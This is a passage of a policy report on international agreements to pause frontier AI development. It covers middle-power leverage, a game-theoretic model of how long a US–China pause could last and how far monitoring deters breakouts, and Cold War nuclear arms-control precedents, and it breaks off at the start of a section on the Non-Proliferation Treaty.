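A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a forum without the United States or China cannot legally oblige the absent country to do anything. Including both doesn't guarantee restraint either. Ministers from the Group of 20, which includes both countries, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies on 2 September. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as innovation policy, workforce development, intellectual property, standards and investment, a list that does not include limits on AI.

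Middle powers have other ways to apply pressure, and the most tested is access to their markets. Brookings says that the prospect of losing European customers has changed how large American technology companies behave. AI companies, most of them American, discussed the EU's code for general-purpose models with the EU's AI Office, and CERRE considers the EU's AI Act the furthest-reaching law of its kind. The EU has since delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Market access also has an important limit, because a company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to follow European rules but could still train a more dangerous one in Texas and use it only internally.

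Control over supplies could have a greater effect, because it affects whether companies can train models at all. Europe, Japan and South Korea provide the machines that print chips, specialised materials and much of the fast memory that AI processors need. An export ban could slow both American and Chinese developers. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, since Washington could respond by restricting processors or cloud services, or by using its security relationships as pressure. It hopes that mutual dependence will make everyone more careful. That may be wise, but a government that rules out withholding supplies, its strongest source of leverage, will gain less from them in a negotiation.

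Joint purchasing is less confrontational. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, roughly 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of spending in fields such as telecommunications and defence, and open their tenders to each other's suppliers. It compares this to the early orders that helped establish Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and nobody responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American providers.

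Most of that €2 trillion pays for things that have little to do with AI, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. Brookings also designed the plan to preserve independence rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. Buyers could still require safety tests and prompt reports of serious incidents. Companies might then find it easier to apply the same standards everywhere, although this would again affect the models they sell more than the ones they use only internally.

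Middle powers could offer cooperation on chips and markets in return for, say, copies of incident warnings or a vote on changes to a future agreement. The countries that make chips have the best chance of getting such terms. Togo and Dominica have no comparable market or supply chain to offer. Even if the middle powers bargained well, most outside states would still depend on others to represent them.

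## How long two rivals can keep a pause while a third catches up

If the United States and China stopped developing frontier AI, every country behind them would gain ground. The speed of that catch-up would determine how long each power had to react if the other cheated, and how long an outside state would need to reach the level where the two had stopped.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the first of these problems in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan asks how long a leader and a follower could keep a voluntary pause when either might secretly break it. The model has only two players, but its formulas can also give a rough answer about a third.

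The inputs are illustrative. Some come from a forecasting group's judgement and Gan chose the others, so the dates below show how the parts of the problem relate to each other but are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The follower in the model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

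T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The symbols have these meanings:

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.
- G₀ is the gap in capability at the moment the leader halts.
- a is the capability that the follower's own research adds each month.
- u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research, both measured at the halt.
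- ln is the natural logarithm.

A follower that is six months behind, kept pace with the leader before the pause and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion has a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13% a month, and takes 12 months to catch up. At its original speed it would need six months, but it slows down as it approaches because there is less left to copy. By the end it moves at a fifth of that speed. A follower that relied entirely on its own research wouldn't slow down, and would catch up in six months.

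The 6 and 12 months come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used these two judgements to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The result is sensitive to both. With a 12-month catch-up time, a raw lead of four months implies that 94% of the progress comes from diffusion, while a lead of eight months implies 58%.

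The formula also leaves out theft, because it treats diffusion as a steady flow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that a rival could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's trained parameters or the secrets behind it. A follower that did this would skip the slow final stretch of catching up.

A leader that pauses alone has about a year before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer, and most of its advantage over a solo pause comes from the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers this to 29% if only the leader stops and 27% if both do. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7%.

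Those figures assume that the first country to finish developing AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Other countries should care about this assumption at least as much as the two powers do, because they would have no say in how the winner used its position.

### What stops the two from cheating

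A breakout is a secret advance by a country that has promised restraint. To see when a breakout would pay, Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one races and 40% if both do. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out. Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control are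 not based on evidence.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating, so without monitoring both race. If monitoring reveals that one country has cheated, the other gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by continuing to wait. Its threat to restart is therefore credible, and the cheat also ends up with 1.0.

The response window, w, is the number of months a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if somebody were cheating. The chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so it rises with more monitoring or a longer window.

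An agreement has to meet two conditions. The first is deterrence, which means that cheating must not pay on average:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Here ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. The second condition is participation. Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27 in the same units as the payoffs, and neither will spend more than it gains by pausing instead of racing:

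m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/27 ≈ 0.056

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.056, using unrounded inputs). Gan calls this minimum the critical window. In a shorter window, the burden of monitoring enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

Deterrence needs little monitoring. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, 0.032 findings a month is enough. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, and 68% of breakouts would succeed before they were caught. A government would still hold back, because it would be risking a good outcome to gain a slightly better one. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. This leaves outside states poorly protected if a new leader in either capital values control more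 than the treaty's negotiators assumed.

### Why the agreement ends at month 18.9

In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips while AI development is paused. Their compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. Parrack uses a similar conversion, in which 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed.

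A country that breaks out in the second year therefore starts from the same capability as one that breaks out on the first day, but with far more chips. It reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side has less time to respond:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
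| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would do better by racing, for a payoff of 1.0. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as when the pause began, so nothing visible has changed by then.

This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the critical window shrinks to 3.45 months and the two rivals can cooperate until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then, the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed. The pause can't begin if the critical window is longer than the 12 months available, which happens at about 1.75 times the original cost. At double the cost, the window is 13.79 months.

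Slow responses also bring forward the last workable date for a pause. It moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so at the original cost of monitoring the two could never begin a pause. This counts against the hope that a more equal relationship between Washington and Beijing would make a pause easier.

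Nobody knows how burdensome monitoring would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of the methods it reviews need years of research before anyone could use them. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, but the risk of leaked secrets, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, would make each country willing to accept less monitoring.

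One of Gan's own checks shows that the 18.9-month limit depends on what a cheat would gain. In the main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But if the leader waited 36 months and restarted on schedule, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for coercion.

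The other check replaces the assumed risks with those the scenario produces, including the 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. Restarting after a breakout would then be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works from then until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the agreement lasts about three days, because avoiding the race is worth less.

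The response window shrinks as long as compute keeps growing, and that trend is more reliable than the date. If the two powers also stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking, at least in the model. However, Plan A expects data centres to grow enormously.

A limit anywhere near 18.9 months would be too short for many who want a slowdown. The pause in Plan A lasts about five years, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He makes the argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

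### A third country reaches the frozen frontier

The rest of this section applies Gan's formulas to a third country, which Gan does not do. Calculations not credited to Gan are original to this report.

Suppose that an outside state has an AI programme 12 months behind the leader when the two powers halt. Like the follower above, it has been keeping pace and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion, so u is again about 3.9. The same formula then gives a catch-up time of twice the raw lead:

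T* ≈ 2 × 12 = 24 months

The programme arrives two years into a five-year pause, close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to need if both powers stopped. By the same calculation, any programme that starts less than about 30 months behind and relies on diffusion to the same degree arrives before the pause ends.

The formula assumes that the newcomer's own research stays at one speed. If its research capacity doubles every year instead, as Gan assumes for the follower, it arrives after about 22 months. The table gives both versions, and shows what happens if the newcomer can copy less or do less research of its own once the pause begins:

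| The newcomer, 12 months behind | Months to catch up, steady research | Months to catch up, growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 24 | 22 |
| Diffusion halved | 33 | 26 |
| Own research halved | 33 | 29 |
| Both halved | 48 | 34 |
| No diffusion at all | 59 | 31 |

Every figure is below 60 months, the length of a five-year pause. Even with complete secrecy, a newcomer with steady research would catch up near the end of the pause, and one whose compute kept growing would catch up in the third year.

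Other countries would find it much easier to reach a frontier that has stopped than to keep up with a moving one, though Brookings and Astral Codex Ten may be right that they cannot keep up while it moves. On Gan's assumptions, a newcomer trying to reach a stopped frontier would need to do only as much research of its own as about 1% of the leader's compute could produce. Epoch AI estimates that the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 7% of American capacity in October 2025.

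Once the newcomer draws level with the leaders, it has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research to pass them. With steady research, it would gain about as much capability in the remaining three years of the pause as the leaders used to add in seven months. If its compute doubled every six months, it could go from AI that automates coding, where Gan's example freezes the frontier, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field by around month 53 of the five-year pause. But it would need almost 500 times as much compute as it started with, and it is hard to see how a country could acquire that without help from the chip-making states.

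Limits on chips would therefore do little to stop an outside state from reaching a paused frontier, but much more to stop it from going further. How much safety this provides depends on the level of capability at which the frontier is paused. Plan A would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and even a small advance beyond that could be dangerous.

The two powers would have roughly two years to bring such a country into their agreement. In Gan's main example, however, their own cooperation ends sooner, at month 18.9. The newcomer becomes the tighter limit only if the two first solve their problem with each other. Halving the cost of monitoring, for example, would keep the pause going until month 31.8 if there were no newcomer.

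### Fear of a third country can stop the pause from starting

The two powers would expect a third country to catch up, so they might value a pause less from the start. Suppose this lowers each one's payoff for a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.2. Suppose also that the other three payoffs stay the same, since a country that is still advancing can stay ahead of the third.

The fear affects both of Gan's conditions. A breakout becomes more tempting compared with cooperation:

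ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.2 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.606

The monitoring each country is willing to pay for also falls, to at most (2.2 − 1.0)/27, or about 0.044 findings a month. The critical window rises to 0.606/0.044, or about 13.6 months. Only 12 months are available, so the pause fails at the start. This happens even if the third country builds nothing, as long as the two powers believe it could.

The drop from 2.5 to 2.2 is invented, but it can be interpreted as a rise in risk. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% when both countries pause and 20% when one advances. If an outside state's programme raised the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 20%, the payoff would fall to 2.2. The pause becomes impossible even at a payoff of about 2.26, which corresponds to a risk of about 18%.

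The result depends heavily on holding the other payoffs fixed, but a newcomer might be dangerous whatever the two powers did. If it counted as one more advancing country in every case, a successful breakout would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, and its payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, the same as the payoff from cooperating. Neither power would then gain by cheating on the other. Fear of a third country undermines the pause only if the two powers expect to handle the newcomer better by advancing than by standing still. Governments that already justify racing by pointing to a rival seem likely to expect this.

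### What would give the pause more time

A pause would reduce diffusion because the leaders would have fewer new results to publish, and they could also guard the old ones better. Halving diffusion would delay the newcomer by 4 to 9 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead increase diffusion through open research, letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Doubling diffusion would bring the newcomer to the frontier in about 16 to 18 months.

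If diffusion is unchanged and research is steady, a compute shortage would have to make a third country's own research about 13 times slower before the country missed a five-year deadline for catching up. A shortage that severe is possible for a country that cannot buy advanced chips at all, but most middle powers can buy them today. The AI Futures Project also warns of "dark compute", unmonitored chips outside an agreement, and wants governments to prevent it from building up before a deal exists.

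Gan suggests that an agreement could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and could verify this along with the pause. In the example, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The same reduction in risk would help less if the two powers feared a newcomer. Their payoff would rise from 2.2 to about 2.3, so they would start the pause but keep it for only three or four months. Halving the cost of monitoring would help them more, letting them cooperate until about month 19.

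The two powers could respond jointly to a third programme by restricting its chips, offering it a share of the benefits if it stopped, or threatening it. If this removed the fear, their payoff would return to 2.5, and having a common opponent might even raise it. But restricting chips would turn a restraint agreement partly into a denial agreement, and a country that had broken no promise would be worse off so that the other two could keep their agreement.

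A treaty could also let its members withdraw if an outsider gets close to catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute for five years. Any member could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a non-member obtained enough chips to match the treaty's limit. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members should have time to stay ahead. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

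An exit of this kind might make governments more willing to join, but it would also let either power use a third country's progress, real or exaggerated, as a lawful reason to resume. If one power had to wait out the four-month notice period before responding to a breakout by the other, then on Gan's timeline the agreement in the main example would stop working before the end of its fourth month. The treaty would need a separate rule that let members respond to proven cheating at once.

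## How US–Soviet arms limits affected other states

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept treaty limits on their nuclear forces from 1972 until February 2026. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons throughout and negotiated none of these treaties. This is the longest case of two leading powers restraining themselves while others stayed free of the limits. It also helps test the worry, based on Gan's formulas, that a third country can end the restraint by catching up.

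| Agreement | In force | What the two powers agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Limits on defences against long-range missiles |
| SALT I, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks | 1972–1977 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | From 1973 | Consultation in a crisis, with no limits on weapons |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | Ceilings on long-range missiles and bombers |
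| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Ceilings on deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers |

### Gains for states that signed nothing

A small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of its missiles would get through. Britain had four missile submarines with 16 missiles each and could not keep them all at sea, so a large Soviet missile defence might have made the British force useless. France and China had the same problem. The ABM Treaty let each superpower defend only two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one area. China benefited from the limits on American defences as well as Soviet ones. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had justified a planned missile defence mainly as protection against a future Chinese attack.

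The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty only partly benefited other countries, because it let the Soviet Union keep a missile defence site around Moscow. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to get its warheads past that site. The benefit was also temporary, because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and the countries that had benefited had no vote on the withdrawal.

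The INF Treaty did more for other countries. Its main target was the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of up to 5,000 km. Roughly 170 SS-20 launchers were in Soviet Asia, within reach of Japan, China and South Korea. In Reykjavík in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in principle to remove such missiles from Europe but let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere, which would have left the Soviet Union with 33 SS-20s in Asia.

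Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, had argued since 1983 that a deal on missiles in Europe should not leave Soviet missiles in Asia. Gorbachev agreed to give up the Asian missiles in July 1987, and the treaty applied worldwide. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Japan and China gave up nothing in return. But the superpowers had their own reason to prefer a total ban, since any missile an inspector saw would then be a violation.

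### Other countries' weapons in the bargaining

In the SALT talks, the Soviet Union wanted to count every weapon that could reach the other superpower's territory. According to Russian Life (2007), this would have included American bombers based in Europe but left out Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. SALT I covered neither these bombers nor these missiles. Moscow then claimed compensation for the submarines of America's allies.

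According to the text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation announced nine days before the signing that it would accept a NATO total of 50 modern missile submarines. It claimed the right to match any more that the allies built.

| | Submarines | Missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| American ceiling in the agreement | 44 | 710 |
| Soviet ceiling in the agreement | 62 | 950 |
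| NATO total in the Soviet statement | 50 | 800 |
| Allied share of that total | 9 | 144 |

The Soviet Union called the agreed ceilings only partial compensation for an imbalance in submarine deployments, in effect counting British and French submarines as part of the American total. The United States rejected this reasoning, and both sides repeated their positions on the day they signed. Britain and France did not exceed nine submarines while the agreement lasted, so the two sides never had to settle the dispute.

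In Article XII of SALT II, according to the text at FAS, each party promised not to get around the treaty "through any other state or states". Without this rule, a superpower could have given an ally the weapons that it could no longer build for itself. European allies feared that the agreement would stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology, and the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* dates the first public worries to a NATO meeting in December 1977. Washington assured them that existing cooperation would continue, and in 1980 it agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles. Because the treaty never took legal effect, Moscow had little chance to challenge the sale under it.

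The bigger problem for Europe was that SALT did not limit the Soviet SS-20. The talks covered land-based missiles with ranges above about 5,500 km, and the SS-20's range fell just short of that. SALT II did bar the Soviet Union from producing the third stage of the SS-16, a longer-range missile whose first two stages were used in the SS-20. This kept Moscow from turning SS-20s into missiles that could reach the United States, but it did not restrict the SS-20s that could already reach Bonn or Tokyo.

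Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, argued in 1977 that equality between the superpowers' long-range forces made the Soviet advantage in Europe more dangerous. Two years later NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. NZPA-Reuter's *Some misgivings in Europe* said Europeans had watched SALT II "from the side-lines", but Ralph Dietl's history *Beyond Parity* credits NATO allies with broadening the bilateral process until it produced the INF talks. The allies had bargaining power because the United States needed their territory for its missiles. Japan was not going to host any of the missiles, so it had to rely on persuasion.

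West Germany's missiles nearly held up the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. West Germany, which was not a party to the treaty, owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. Moscow wanted the missiles gone, but Washington answered that a bilateral treaty could not cover another country's missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl at first objected that his country would be more exposed without them. To let the superpowers finish their agreement, he promised in August 1987 to dismantle West Germany's missiles once the superpowers had eliminated their own.

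The Soviet Union had a similar, undisclosed arrangement. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they held about 70 SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty, and Washington accused it of bad faith. The treaty did not bind the new owners, and Bulgaria did not destroy the last of the missiles until 2002.

The closest precedent for the US–China incident channel is the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to talk but did not limit weapons. They promised "urgent consultations" if a dispute risked nuclear war, including a dispute between other countries. Leonid Brezhnev had first proposed that the two never use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have weakened the American promise to defend Western Europe. The final text preserved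 obligations to allies, and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, secretly helped the Americans draft it. The French government had no such role and feared that the superpowers would rule jointly.

The Middle East war of October 1973 tested that fear within four months. Washington and Moscow negotiated ceasefire terms with each other but then disagreed over enforcing them, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert before telling most of its allies. The war did not lead to joint rule, but the complaint that the two powers would handle other countries' crises without consulting them was accurate.

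### Why even two rivals rarely agree

Together, these treaties cover a small part of what the superpowers built. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep arming, even when a deal would save both sides money, because inspectors would learn things that could help the other side in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere.

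In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal has to make secret arming unattractive. If the states value the next period almost as much as the present one, this requires approximately

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
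- S is what the two states together gain from having a deal.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught.
- k is the cost of trying.

With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 3, G = 20 and k = 0.5, the monitoring state must detect at least 44% of attempts. If the prize G rises to 30, the state must detect at least 81%.

Besides this minimum level of monitoring, there is a maximum, above which inspectors would see so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Rivals can agree only if the minimum is below the maximum, or if spies and satellites can meet the minimum without inspections. In Gan's model, the expense of monitoring sets the maximum, but Coe and Vaynman consider that expense negligible.

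The Cold War cases fit the theory fairly well. A proposed freeze on missile launchers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Between the two, satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The first INF talks stalled partly over an American proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which American officials themselves later decided they could not accept. The second round produced a narrower scheme, in which inspectors would watch one production plant with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed nothing about other missiles.

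In a 1951 estimate quoted in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the CIA called catching Soviet concealment and protecting American secrets "largely contradictory" aims. Coe and Vaynman also report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for the United States, confident that Moscow would refuse.

Domestic politics also played a part. Gorbachev's government came to believe that the Soviet military resisted inspectors largely to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, reportedly argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

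The superpowers tended to limit weapons they could safely verify, which were not always the ones that most threatened other countries. Satellites could count missile silos but could not keep track of an SS-20 missile on a truck at night.

### China and the end of the INF Treaty

In 1987 China was a minor missile power, and the INF Treaty placed no limits on it. Over the next thirty years China built a large force of the kinds of missiles that the US and the Soviet Union had given up. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US Pacific Command, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, and that about 95% of them would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. One of the newer missiles, the DF-26, has a range of about 4,000 km and can reach the American bases on Guam.

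Russia was the first to complain about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Vladimir Putin said in February 2007 that it bound only Russia and the United States while other countries armed. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They made the accusation public in 2014 and said in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied that the missile's range violated the treaty.

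Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. His administration cited Russia's violation of the treaty and China's build-up. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, said the Chinese were stockpiling missiles "because they're not bound by" the treaty. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

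Russia's violation of the INF Treaty explains the timing of the US withdrawal better than China's missiles do. China had never been a party to the treaty, and its missiles had already worried American officials under Barack Obama, who kept the United States in it. Most NATO allies supported the withdrawal because of Russia. The United States could also counter China with missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty never restricted.

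But China made the treaty less valuable to both parties, so they had less reason to save it. Washington had less to lose by leaving than it would have had in 1990. If Putin meant what he said in 2007, Russia cheated partly because of China and other armed neighbours, so the two explanations overlap. The treaty would probably have survived China's growth for longer if Russia had complied, though under increasing strain.

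Other countries lost what they had gained from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after it ended. In 2024, the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Ukraine had taken on the treaty's obligations after the Soviet Union broke up.

### China and the end of New START

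New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Its term was ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into a new agreement, and American officials set out Chinese flags beside empty seats at talks with Russia in Vienna. China refused to attend, saying its arsenal was far smaller than those of the other two countries.

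Joe Biden then extended the treaty for the full five years. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that he set no conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons the treaty did not cover. The treaty could be extended only once, so the two powers would need a new agreement by 5 February 2026.

The relationship with Russia broke down first. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and from August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, according to NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the New START Treaty*. Washington had already broken off strategic talks with Moscow because of the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and information exchanges. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear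 Arms Control* describes arms control as precarious even before the invasion.

Meanwhile China's arsenal roughly tripled, from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024, according to US Defense Department estimates. The department expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China was still far behind the United States and Russia, which each have around 4,000 warheads in their military stockpiles. Some American strategists nevertheless began to argue that a ceiling chosen to balance Russia was too low to deter Russia and China together.

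If Washington and Moscow both reason that way, no set of numbers will satisfy them. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States and China combined:

A ≥ R + C and R ≥ A + C

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2C, which is possible only if China has no weapons. Governments don't have to demand equality with everyone else combined, and they probably don't need it for deterrence. But a third arsenal raises the question of whether to demand it, which doesn't come up under a two-party ceiling.

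In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits after it expired. Trump turned this down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The association, which campaigns for disarmament, blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. By December 2026 the United States had not begun negotiating limits with Russia or China.

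China played a more direct part here than in the end of the INF Treaty. The war in Ukraine and Russia's conduct explain why there were no inspections and no successor treaty. They don't fully explain why Washington refused to continue the numerical limits informally, which Moscow had offered to do and which would have required little of the United States. Washington's stated wish for a better deal that included China is relevant to that decision. Even so, limits without inspections were less valuable than the original treaty, and a president who wanted more freedom to build weapons might have refused them anyway.

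The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day that Trump and Xi also talked about AI. They announced a dialogue on nuclear risks but no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons, more than half of the American military stockpile. Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. If Trump described the Chinese position correctly, China still makes that demand in private.

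### Applying the record to AI

AI talks would probably raise a dispute like the one over allied submarines in SALT. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American companies run data centres in many countries. China could reasonably ask for these to count towards an American limit. The United States would want to stop a Chinese developer from moving a banned project to, say, Malaysia, which would require a clause like SALT II's Article XII. Britain and Malaysia would then live under terms they had not signed, much as West Germany did with its Pershings.

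Arms limits can also shift danger to other states. SALT limited the missiles that the US and the Soviet Union aimed at each other, but not those aimed at Europe and Asia. An AI agreement that covered only dangers to the US and China, such as attacks on each other's nuclear command, could leave both free to develop systems for use against other countries.

Verification is harder to compare between arms and AI. Coe and Vaynman recount that between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. They could not agree to limit military aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. A data centre is as visible as a battleship, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a prohibited model or serving customers. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe describe the general dilemma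 that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids part of this dilemma by banning large training runs for any purpose, but this also gives up their civilian benefits.

Inspectors might be able to check training runs without exposing a company's methods by using equipment that, like the INF sensor, reveals only the one fact they need. Negotiators had an easier job in 1987 because they knew which missile they were looking for. They could also be sure that a destroyed missile was gone, whereas a developer that deletes a trained model may have kept a copy.

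The nuclear record is least useful for predicting how soon a country outside an AI treaty would threaten it. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and an American president first cited its missiles as a reason for leaving a treaty 54 years later. The delay was partly China's choice. A government can feel safe with 200 warheads against thousands if enough of them would survive an attack, so for decades China had no pressing need to catch up. An AI company a year behind the frontier has a stronger incentive to catch up because it loses customers to better models. If an AI treaty had New START's ten-year term and halted the frontier, and an outsider caught up as quickly as Gan's formulas suggest, the outsider's progress would give the signatories a reason to leave in year two or three.

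## How the two superpowers kept nuclear weapons from others

Two powers can agree to hold back a third country that they both fear. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1960s, before they agreed to any limits on their own arsenals. They drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which nearly every other state has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. It is the closest precedent for a denial agreement on AI. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Scholars disagree about how much credit the superpowers deserve for this and about why they cooperated.

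### How the rivals came to agree

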